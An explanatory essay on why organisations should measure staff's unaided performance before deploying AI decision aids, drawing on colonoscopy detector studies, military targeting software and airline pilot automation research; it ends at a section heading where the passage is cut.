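# Measuring people's unaided performance before they start using AI decision aids

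## AI decision aids, unaided skill and the idea of a baseline

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person a detection, recommendation, ranking or draft judgement, which the person may accept, change or reject. Aided performance is how well the person and the software do a task together. Unaided performance is how well the person does the same task with the software switched off. One can improve while the other declines, so an organisation that observes its staff only while the software is running cannot tell whether they have become better or worse at working alone. To find out after a year or two of use, it needs a baseline, which is a measurement of their unaided performance from before the software arrived.

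### Two decision aids at work

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. The most concerning polyps are adenomas, because they can turn into cancer. A single examination misses about 26% of adenomas, according to Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Some of the missed adenomas are outside the camera's view, while others appear on the screen but the doctor fails to recognise them. A polyp detector can help with the second group. It is an extra device that processes the camera's picture during the examination, using a neural network that has learned the shape and structure of polyps. The network draws a green box around anything suspicious, and the doctor decides whether it is a polyp. Success is usually measured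 by the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, covers much more of a job. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the research institute CSIS, describes computer-vision models that search live satellite and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts review these labels. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm can propose and rank forces that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, help analysts ask questions about incoming intelligence and find patterns across thousands of detections. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted a Pentagon official who said the system had about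 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

CSIS recounts that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team with more than 2,000 staff. The exercises measured the team's performance with Maven, so the result does not show how the same 20 people would perform if the system were down.

### Why unaided skill may change

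The most familiar worry is lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling* reviews accounts in which doctors who hand a task to software lose chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. By the time the system went away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Practice can also move from one part of a job to another. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that before such tools people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Analysts who no longer gather data may get worse at it but better at analysis.

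Using a decision aid also changes how people pay attention, since checking a tool's output differs from searching for oneself. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that a doctor used to step-by-step prompts may keep reasoning one step at a time after the prompts are gone, when planning ahead would work better. In the best-known field result, Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after an AI detector was introduced. Researchers offered loss of focus as one explanation, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out why critics doubt that skill was lost. A single low score can't show whether a doctor has lost focus, which might return in days, or lost a skill, which would need retraining.

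A person may also learn from the tool. Each green box shows a trainee what a polyp can look like and where to look. Orzeszko and colleagues followed six doctors, three trained with a detector and three without, through the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then did without AI. Those trained with the detector found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the others. With only three doctors in each group and no random assignment, much of the gap could be due to other differences between the doctors. The result is still evidence against assuming that using the tool can only reduce skill. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviewed experiments, mostly with students, and found effects on unaided ability that ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, apparently depending on how much of the thinking people did themselves.

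### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the tool did the work from the start. Writers on medical education add mis-skilling, which *AI In Dental Education* describes as picking up flawed reasoning by uncritically accepting wrong output. An experienced endoscopist (a doctor who does colonoscopies) can suffer deskilling. A trainee who has always worked with an AI detector has no unaided skill to lose yet, but may end up with the same weak unaided performance.

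A baseline can reveal skill that an experienced doctor has lost, but not skill that a trainee has failed to gain. If researchers measure an experienced doctor before the detector arrives and again later with it off, any loss large enough to stand out from chance will show as a lower score. A trainee's first score is close to the bottom of the scale, so almost any later score will be higher, whether the trainee has learned as much as earlier trainees did or half as much. To detect the shortfall, researchers need to know how skilled the trainee would have been by now after ordinary training, and no earlier measurement of that trainee can tell them. Other trainees who learned without the tool can supply the comparison, which is why Orzeszko and colleagues compared one group of doctors with another.

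Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, make a related point about ordinary assessments. These can show that a skill has deteriorated, because people fail where they used to pass, but there is no such change to see when the skill was never learned. They also caution that there is not yet direct evidence of never-skilling in medical trainees, and they do not consider every case harmful. For example, they argue that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard, and never learned to operate without it, do not need that skill. That reasoning depends on the equipment always being available, which is more likely in a hospital than in a war.

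### What counts as a baseline

A baseline is a measurement of a person or group taken before deployment, against which later measurements are compared. Deployment here means the introduction of an AI decision aid into people's work. Armed forces also use the word for sending troops abroad, so a soldier's "pre-deployment test" could come before either event. From here on, "deployment" has only the first meaning, and the phrase for troops is "being sent overseas".

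The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Kelly and Cotton, would have the Secretary of Defense study how AI affects soldiers' skills. The research would have to take "baseline measurements of task performance and cognitive capabilities" before people use an AI system, follow them during aided work, test them with the AI removed or unavailable, and then measure how long they take to return to the baseline. Task performance here means how well people do the job itself or a sample of it. Cognitive capabilities are general abilities such as attention, memory, processing speed and reasoning, which psychologists measure with tests that are not samples of the job. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on 4 June 2026, and Senator Kelly's office (2026) has since listed its key provisions among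 those in the defence authorisation bill for 2027.

Whether a baseline is measured for a person or a group matters in practice, because a stable group average doesn't show that each member's performance is stable. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors before they had a polyp detector, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the average unaided share hardly changed, from 28.3% before to 27.2% after. But one of the six went from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another went from 14.3% to 27.7%. Chance may explain much of that increase, since the doctor did only 47 examinations in the last phase.

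Several other measures are mistaken for baselines. A norm is the distribution of scores in a reference population, and it shows how a person compares with others but not whether that person has changed. A control group is made up of people who never get the AI, and measuring them over the same months shows what would have happened anyway. A minimum standard is a level that everyone should reach. For the adenoma detection rate, Orzeszko and colleagues give the recommended minimum as 25%. A doctor whose rate falls from 40% to 30% still meets that standard, while one whose rate has always been 22% fails it despite no decline.

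Most organisations already have a record of past output, which makes it the most tempting substitute. It can serve as a baseline if people were working unaided at the time and the analyst can allow for whatever else has changed. The results for the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study show why such changes matter. Their pooled unaided rate rose from 31.9% before the detector was introduced to 36.3% after it was removed, but most of that rise can be explained without any learning. Three doctors with low rates did 299 of the 678 examinations in the first phase but only 56 of the 476 in the last. If every doctor's rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would still have risen to about 35.8%. The share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom these doctors found such polyps less often, also fell, from 26% to 15%. This is a change in case mix, the make-up of the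 cases that people handle. Case mix is a common confounder, meaning something other than the AI decision aid that differs between the compared periods or groups and affects the result.

Published papers use "baseline" more loosely. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations lowered medical students' accuracy below "a no-explanation baseline", which was a control condition. Greengrass mentions a language model that beat "physician baselines", meaning doctors used for comparison. Neither baseline was an earlier measurement of the same people, so readers of AI studies should check who produced a baseline score and when.

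### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Comparing a person's aided and unaided work today shows how much the tool helps them now. Comparing their unaided work today with their unaided work before deployment shows how their own ability has changed, and only this comparison needs a baseline. Comparing their performance with the population's shows where they stand, and needs a norm. The US military has had to choose between the last two comparisons in its cognitive testing for brain injury, and *Pentagon to roll out new test to assess troops' cognitive performance* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a new test is on the way. The invented scores below, out of 100, are for two doctors who read the same kind of medical image.

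| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before deployment | 82 | 51 |
| Unaided, now | 74 | 60 |
| Aided, now | 89 | 71 |
| Average unaided score in the profession | 66 | 66 |
| **Aided now minus unaided now** | +15 | +11 |
| **Unaided now minus unaided before** | −8 | +9 |
| **Unaided now minus the profession's average** | +8 | −6 |

Doctor A benefits greatly from the tool and performs better than most colleagues without it, but worse than before. Doctor B's unaided performance is below average but has improved. A manager who tested both doctors today and compared them with the norm would worry about Doctor B and miss Doctor A's decline.

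There is also a mixed comparison, of aided work now with unaided work before, and it is the one that an organisation gets by default when it compares its results from before and after deployment. For Doctor A it gives 89 − 82 = +7, apparently good news. Fan's notation shows what has gone into that number. Write K₀ for unaided ability at baseline, K₁ for unaided ability after a period of use, and Y for the result with the tool, all on one scale. Then

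Y − K₀ = (Y − K₁) + (K₁ − K₀),

which for Doctor A is 7 = 15 + (−8). The gain from the tool has covered the loss of skill.

*A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* gives an example of the mixed comparison. Three endoscopists at a rural American hospital found adenomas in 30.1% of colonoscopies before they had a detector and in 35.8% with it, a relative rise of almost 19% "above baseline". The first figure is a proper baseline, but the second is aided. The doctors' own ability may have stayed the same, or it may have dropped by three points while the detector added nearly nine. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires an AI-off period, working time during which the organisation deliberately disables the aid. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) includes such periods at intervals in a computer simulation,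 and divides the change in unaided performance between consecutive periods by the time between them. A negative rate means that unaided skill is declining, even if aided performance looks good.

Pedersen and colleagues could separate the detector's help from changes in the doctors' own skill because the doctors went back to working without the detector. While it was on, the less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. After it was removed, the odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 1.03 times what they had been at the start, in a model that accounted for which doctor did each examination. The detector had helped, and the doctors' own skill showed no clear change. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.79 to 1.34, is wide enough to include a moderate loss or gain of skill.

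## The argument for measuring before deployment

The comparison that Pedersen and colleagues made also depended on data from before the detector arrived. The argument for collecting such data elsewhere has five premises:

1. Unaided skill still matters after deployment.
2. Unaided skill may change.
3. People's aided work will not reveal the change.
4. Later tests of unaided skill will not reveal it on their own.
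5. Nobody can recover the earlier state once people have started using the tool.

Where all five conditions hold, an organisation that wants to know how a decision aid has affected its staff needs to measure them before introducing it. The conditions don't hold everywhere, because some skills stop mattering and some organisations already have records good enough to serve as a baseline.

### Which unaided skills still matter

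A loss of unaided skill can be harmless, or even a side effect of people spending their time better. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. An endoscopist with a dependable polyp detector might put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel lining, identifying the growths that matter and choosing the next step. A test of unaided detection would show the decline in detection but not any improvement in the other parts of the work.

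The Polish study does not establish that reallocation is already happening, although van de Sande and colleagues write that it does. Either reallocation or a loss of skill could explain the fall in unaided detection. Telling the two apart requires scores on the other parts of the job, from before and after AI was introduced. There is also some evidence against reallocation. In a letter published next to that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists with AI assistance moved their eyes less over the bowel lining and more often mistook normal lining for polyps. If the assistance had freed them to inspect more thoroughly, one would expect their eyes to cover more of the lining.

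Even so, van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need if the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule regular AI-off practice. Such audits would reveal a change since deployment only if the hospital first measured unaided performance before introducing the detector, so a hospital that likes the proposal has a reason to start early.

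Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, wants US Army leaders to make these choices deliberately by drawing a "competence line". They would decide which tasks should move to machines, which suit people and machines together, and which skills soldiers must keep without any machine, then train and assess soldiers accordingly. Some tasks are clearly better left to machines. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the best angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. A baseline of how well those pilots would handle a launch manually is therefore unnecessary.

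Outages create the clearest need to measure unaided performance before deployment. Someone who has to carry on when the tool fails needs the whole skill that the tool replaced. How much this matters depends on the job. A hospital with a broken detector can postpone routine examinations, but an army can't postpone a battle when the enemy jams its network. Seck (2026) reports in *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* that commanders already warn troops about relying on GPS.

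People also need their own skill to catch misleading advice. A doctor has to notice when the detector has drawn a green box around a harmless fold or missed a polyp. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never become able to recognise its mistakes, though it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers. A baseline for this purpose should include cases the tool is likely to get wrong. Otherwise a doctor could keep a good average on easy polyps while losing the ability to spot the flat, faint ones that the detector misses.

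Supervising the tool is partly a new skill. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, expects soldiers to spend more time interpreting and challenging machine output, and warns that the skills they stop using may become too difficult to regain. Before deployment, nobody can measure how well an analyst questions Maven's recommendations, but they can measure how well the analyst judges the underlying imagery. An analyst who lost that ability would have little basis for challenging the recommendations.

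Even if soldiers only have to be good enough, and the Army tests them every year without AI against a pass mark, a baseline is still useful. The annual test shows who can safely work alone today. But as with the minimum adenoma detection rate, people can get worse and still pass, and without an earlier score nobody has a reason to ask whether the decline will continue next year.

### How aided work hides a change

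The argument requires only that unaided performance might change, and the evidence on the direction of change is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. An editorial about another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* and calls the result reassuring. If researchers knew that a detector reduced every doctor's skill by the same proportion, a hospital could allow for it. Since they don't know even the direction, each hospital has to measure the effect on its own doctors.

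Skills also fade at different speeds. In a study led by Stephen Casner of NASA and described by Werfelman (2015), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were still strong, even among those who said they seldom practised, but they did worse at mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. The study's paper, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, cites earlier research which similarly found that hand-eye skills, once learned well, need only occasional practice, while cognitive skills need it more often however good the original training was. Most AI decision aids take over recognition and judgement, so they may affect the skills that fade faster.

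Aided results can rise while unaided ability falls. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a subsequent exam without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal after only about ten minutes of assistance, in trials with 1,222 people.

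A simple model gives an idea of how much a good tool can hide. Suppose a doctor working alone would spot a share *p* of the polyps on the screen, and a detector flags a share *q*. If the two miss polyps independently, and the doctor accepts every correct flag, together they find

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the share of polyps a doctor finds unaided falls from 80% to 60%, the share found by the doctor and a detector that flags 90% of polyps falls only from 98% to 96%. With a detector that flags half of them, the combined share falls from 90% to 80%, which a hospital would be far more likely to notice. Real doctors and detectors often miss the same difficult polyps, so the exact figures would differ. Still, the better the detector is at finding a type of polyp, the less a hospital can learn from aided results about the doctor's own ability to find it. Pfaff cites a related argument from the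 philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people then pay less attention.

Comparing aided with unaided work after people have started using a tool can make their loss of skill look like a benefit of the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, who carried out the Polish study, note in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues that deskilling may have affected the control groups in trials of AI detectors. Doctors who have lost skill do worse in the examinations without AI, so the detector appears to help more than it does.

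### Comparing airline pilots without a baseline

If an organisation skips the baseline and tests everyone unaided a year after deployment, it can't tell whether a score of 60 is a fall from 70 or a rise from 50. An obvious alternative is to compare people who rely heavily on the tool with people who rely on it less. The Polish researchers cite an example of this comparison from aviation, where the tool is the autopilot.

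Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested how accurately 126 airline pilots could fly an approach by hand. A European airline's crew-scheduling department picked the pilots at random from its long-haul and short-haul fleets and from both ranks. Long-haul pilots get much less practice than short-haul pilots because they make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives the averages for each group.

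| Group | Pilots | Age | Total flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a full-motion simulator. Eight minutes before touchdown the autopilot failed, along with the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. The wind was gusty, and cloud hid the runway until the aircraft descended to 270 feet. The pilots had to follow two radio beams, one marking the line of the runway and the other the correct angle of descent, while the simulator recorded how far they strayed from them.

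The long-haul pilots performed worse, and a pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total flight hours or the time since flight school. The choice of groups helped separate practice from age, because the long-haul first officers were on average almost seven years younger than the short-haul captains. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, could not separate them in this way because it compared 30 short-haul first officers with an average age of 30 and 27 long-haul captains with an average age of 50. Seven of the captains flew outside the limits required for their licence, compared with two of the first officers. An airline could act on that result without any baseline, since a captain who can't meet the standard needs training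 whatever the cause.

Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots from two fleets and concluded that lack of practice erodes skill. They chose the pilots at random, which avoided the bias that arises because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for a flying test. But nobody had assigned pilots to the fleets at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the much heavier A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledge that this could have affected the comparison, although Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike.

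Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that pilots who did a lot of hand-flying in small aircraft early in their careers often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated cockpits. Friedrich (2021) raises the possibility that pilots who trained in highly automated cockpits never had the chance to develop those skills. A skill gap between two groups can therefore combine deskilling, never-skilling and differences unrelated to automation.

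A little algebra makes the problem exact. Let L and S be the average scores of the long-haul and short-haul pilots, with 0 for the time before they joined their present fleets and 1 for the day of the test. Then

L₁ − S₁ = (L₀ − S₀) + [(L₁ − L₀) − (S₁ − S₀)].

The researchers observed only the left-hand side, but they wanted the part in square brackets, the extra change among long-haul pilots. Suppose the long-haul pilots now score 60 and the short-haul pilots 70. If both groups had the same scores at the start, long-haul flying has done nothing to the pilots' skill. But if the airline moved its best hand-flyers to long-haul, and they began at 80 while the others began at 70, they have lost 20 points and the comparison shows a gap of only 10. Lack of practice is still the most plausible explanation for the pilots' results, partly because several earlier studies found the same pattern, but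 the size of the loss is unknown. Earlier scores might also have helped to explain why Casner's pilots seemed to keep their hand-flying skill when these pilots seemed to lose theirs.

The selection problem is likely to be worse with AI tools, because staff can often choose how much to use them. Seck quotes Hunter Ball, a psychologist studying navigation aids, who says someone with very low cognitive ability might always rely on outside guidance. Heavy users would then do badly unaided even if the guidance had never harmed them. In other workplaces, the heavy users might be unusually able enthusiasts, and comparing them with light users would hide a real loss of skill. Randomly chosen control groups avoid the problem, but an organisation has to set them up before everyone has the tool.

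### Asking people and searching old records

Asking people whether they have got worse is the easiest substitute for a baseline, but people can misjudge their own skill. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots perform five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the study, *Diminishing Skills?*, the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, yet their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. The pilots only had to judge their present ability. Judging a change is harder because people must also remember how good they used to be. Self-reports are more useful for finding out how often someone practises or uses the tool, which an organisation will want to know when interpreting test scores.

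Old work records are better evidence, and sometimes they are enough. For them to be sufficient, they must cover unaided work and show whether each person got each case right, by the same measure the organisation will use later. They must include enough cases to give a stable figure for each person or group, and enough detail to adjust for changes in case mix and workload. People must also do some comparable work without the tool after deployment, to provide a figure to compare with the old one.

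Colonoscopy comes close to meeting these conditions, because clinics routinely record what each examination finds. The Polish researchers retrospectively compared 795 examinations from the three months before the detector arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The records showed that the detection rate fell, but were less useful for explaining why. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the detector was in use, so tiredness or haste could have played a part. A baseline test could have ruled out that explanation only if the test conditions had stayed the same while the workload changed.

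Airlines collect far more data, but much of it is less suitable. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) mentions an analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. It also reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the monitoring system. Such records therefore include hand-flying only from occasions when pilots were willing to do it or had no alternative. Their average performance on those occasions could differ considerably from how they would perform in a surprise failure.

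Records are likely to be weakest for jobs that are mainly judgement. An intelligence file may contain only a final assessment edited by several colleagues, with no record of what the first analyst thought, and the right answer may never become known. If the original cases survive, an organisation can sometimes reconstruct more about how people performed unaided. A hospital could ask a radiologist to reread scans they read alone years ago, and compare the new readings with the old reports. But the radiologist may take more care in a test than on a busy afternoon, or remember an unusual scan.

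Without usable records, there is no way to establish later how well people performed before they started using a tool. They could practise without it until their scores levelled off, but those scores might settle above or below where they began. No test can now measure how well Maven's users worked before they had it, but a first unaided test this year could still help reveal any further change.

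### Whether organisations take baselines

In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep the users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring the tools' effects. A former senior military official who had worked on AI for combat suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason. Defense Opinion's *Human Judgment is the Artificial Intelligence Edge* similarly complains that most discussion is about how many tools the department has deployed and how many workflows it has automated, and says the department should also measure people's cognitive capability.

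The US military already takes cognitive baselines on a very large scale, as part of an effort to manage the risks of blasts to the brain. Lee (2026) reports in *Data to Decision* that 351,342 had been taken during initial military training by the end of May 2026. The replacement test that Stassis described also serves mainly to detect brain injury. These scores could still help researchers study AI. A recruit who took the test before ever using Maven could retake it after two years with the system, and a large drop in attention, memory or processing speed would be worth investigating. But the test includes no targeting or intelligence work, so an analyst could lose skill at the job without any change in the score. Testing every AI user this way would also be expensive, and Military Times' *Pentagon needs more resources to meet requirements for assessing blast exposure* (2026) reports that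 the services already lack the staff and technology to finish the required baselines for troops exposed to blasts.

The closest military research is a one-year, $200,000 study that Seck describes at the University of Texas at Arlington. With Defense Department funding, it will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. The study may show how such aids affect attention, but it is not designed to measure troops' unaided performance before they receive a new tool.

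In medicine, the Norwegian trial measured doctors before they had a detector, but it did so as a research project. Regular testing is most established in aviation. The 57 pilots studied by Haslbeck and colleagues attended four simulator sessions a year, and an airline about to introduce an AI decision aid could add an unaided exercise to one of those sessions at little extra cost.

No armed force, hospital, airline or intelligence agency appears to have announced a standing programme that measures staff's unaided performance before giving them an AI decision aid. Public evidence is thin for airlines and intelligence agencies, and the agencies could easily run such a programme without saying so. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage the risks of AI because they have so much control over how they train and test its users. The bill from Senators Kelly and Cotton would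 use some of that control by including baseline measurements in a research programme, but it would not oblige every unit to take them before receiving a new tool.

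## Choosing what to measure: task performance and cognitive capability

An organisation that wants baselines of both task performance and cognitive capability, as in the U.S. Senate bill, has only a few hours of each person's time to measure both. For task performance, it needs a job sample, which can be a set of past cases to judge, a simulator run or a record of results from ordinary work. For cognitive capability, it needs general tests of abilities such as reaction time or memory.

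| Measure | What it captures | Main costs | Change it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored cases with known answers | Accuracy and speed of judgement, on the same material for everyone | Experts' time to choose cases and confirm answers; an hour or two per person | Less care on ordinary busy days; loss of skills outside the test |
| Simulator runs | Performance of a whole task under pressure | Equipment, instructors and time | Small declines, because each run has few chances to fail |
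| Routine outcome rates | Results of real work | Little, if good records exist | Declines on rare cases, or ones that a change in case mix hides |
| General cognitive tests | Attention, memory, processing speed, reasoning | Software and about 20 minutes per person | Loss of knowledge or skill specific to the job |

Some job samples take no extra time. *Military Cognitive Performance and Readiness Assessment Initiative*, a report by ten US Army researchers (Proctor, Heaton et al., 2017), calls these "embedded" measures. Examples include a soldier's accuracy and response times in a live-fire exercise, how well a driver keeps to the lane, and performance on any computer task, such as piloting a drone. The researchers prefer measuring military performance directly to predicting it from a separate cognitive test, but they found only a few validated embedded measures.

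### Whether general tests predict job performance

One cheap cognitive test could suit every job if its scores closely followed performance at work. Proctor and colleagues surveyed military scientists and reviewed about 125 papers to see how well such tests work for soldiers, and they identified four gaps. The most serious was that the US military had many tests but very little evidence linking their scores to standards of job performance, partly because nobody had worked out which mental abilities most military jobs require. The tests also often failed to detect a change until performance had become seriously worse. The other two gaps were poor communication among researchers, and between researchers and the units they were meant to help. The group did not recommend a standard set of tests because it lacked the evidence to choose one.

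Even a sensitive test can be hard to interpret. The psychomotor vigilance test, in which people respond as fast as they can whenever a signal appears, detects lack of sleep very well. But alcohol, distraction and low motivation also affect the result, so a slower score a year after deployment wouldn't show that an AI decision aid was responsible. Measuring only one ability can also mislead. Proctor and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers back from Iraq had faster reactions than before they were sent overseas, but did worse on tests of verbal learning and visual-spatial ability, so measuring reaction time alone would have suggested that they had improved.

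One response is to make cognitive tests more like the job. In *What a Special Operations Cognitive Assessment Should Look Like*, Biggs, Heller and colleagues (2023) say the task must be relevant to operations, leave room for the best people to improve, and be quick. The military's existing test, ANAM, which Stassis reports the Pentagon will replace, includes a task in which people press a button for some stimuli and hold back for others. Biggs and colleagues propose replacing the coloured squares in this task with pictures of threatening and harmless people. Some pictures would change partway through, so that people had to stop a response they had already begun. The proposed task could take as little as five to ten minutes. No results yet show that it predicts performance in the field, and Biggs and colleagues call for research comparing it with a shooting simulator.

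*Examining cognition in action*, by Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, directly compared a more traditional attention test with a realistic shooting task. It studied 356 US infantry soldiers and combat engineers in two rounds. In the attention test, digits flashed on a screen and the soldiers had to press a key for every digit except 3. In a separate session, they carried a realistic laser rifle and saw life-size pictures for one second each. They had to shoot at 25 armed figures and hold their fire at 5 unarmed ones. Soldiers who did better on the attention test were more likely to hold their fire correctly, but the pooled correlation was only 0.184. A soldier one standard deviation below average on the attention test would be expected to score less than four percentage points below average on the unarmed figures.

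The true relationship may be stronger, because with only five unarmed figures, a single mistake lowered a soldier's score by 20 percentage points, and chance must have affected many scores. But the researchers chose an attention test that closely resembled the drill, since both require people to withhold a response, and a less similar test would probably predict less. They also paired a memory test with a drill that involved remembering targets, and the correlation between the two was 0.394 in the first round and 0.038 in the second.

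These correlations also compare different soldiers at about the same time. A study that tests everyone once can't show whether a person whose attention score falls also gets worse at the job, which is what matters for a baseline.

In *Construct Validation of a Remote Brain Health Assessment Battery* (Attarha, 2026), 267 members of the Minnesota National Guard took seven short tests on their own computers, in about 20 minutes. The combined score accounted for 19.2% of the variation in their results on the military's entrance exam, which covers arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary and reading comprehension. Adding age and education raised this to 24.4%. Among the quarter with the lowest online scores, 62% reached the 50th percentile on the entrance exam, compared with 92% of the top quarter.

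This is a useful result for a test that people can take at home, although nobody supervised the soldiers or checked who was taking the test, and Attarha works for the company that makes it. The entrance exam predicts success in training and at work, but a correlation between the two tests doesn't show that the online test does too. The online test accounted for a share of the variation in exam scores equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. If the exam had a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, the correlation between the online test and job performance could mathematically be anything from −0.56 to almost 1. A positive value is much more likely than a negative one, but someone would have to measure it.

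On this evidence, a cognitive test can't replace a job sample, but it can help explain a change in job-sample results. If an analyst's unaided results get worse while attention and memory stay the same, lack of practice is a more likely explanation than illness or exhaustion. If all three decline, the organisation should look for a cause beyond the tool.

### Why aided scores can't stand in for unaided ones

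An organisation that has tried out a tool will already have aided scores for some of its staff, but these may not show who performs best without it. In a board-game experiment published in October 2026, the people who did best with the tool tended to be weaker than others without it.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, recruited people who did not consider themselves skilled at Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Each participant played the closing moves of three games against a computer that always made the best reply. In the first game, 111 people could consult a chatbot that the researchers had given the best next move, while a control group of 100 had no help. The chatbot group finished with an average of 27.26 discs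 and the control group with 21.52. Everyone then played two similar endings without help, and the difference shrank to 0.25 discs, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.58 to 1.09.

Among the 97 people in the chatbot group who finished every game, the correlation between aided and unaided scores was −0.307. Only 11 of the 29 who did well with the chatbot also did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly with it. The way people used the chatbot helps explain the negative correlation. Those who asked it for the next move more often tended to score higher with it and lower without it. One person, whose messages were "where?!" followed by "now?" four times, won the aided game with 33 discs and then averaged 24 alone. Another never asked for a move and lost the aided game with 19 discs, but later tied for the highest unaided average, 36.

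The two groups did about equally well alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot harmed anyone's play. Beginners with a source of perfect moves are also not much like experienced analysts with a fallible detector. When people have to catch the tool's mistakes, their own skill contributes to the aided result, so their aided and unaided scores may well rise together. But the relationship depends on how each person uses the tool, so there is no general way to convert an aided score into an unaided one.

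The experiment also had no proper baseline. Before the chatbot became available, the researchers recorded only each person's first move, confidence in that move and rating of their own skill. People who explained their reasoning to the chatbot did better alone afterwards, but they may have been paying more attention to the board from the start. Li and colleagues recommend that future studies begin with an unaided puzzle.

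### Choosing tasks for an image analyst

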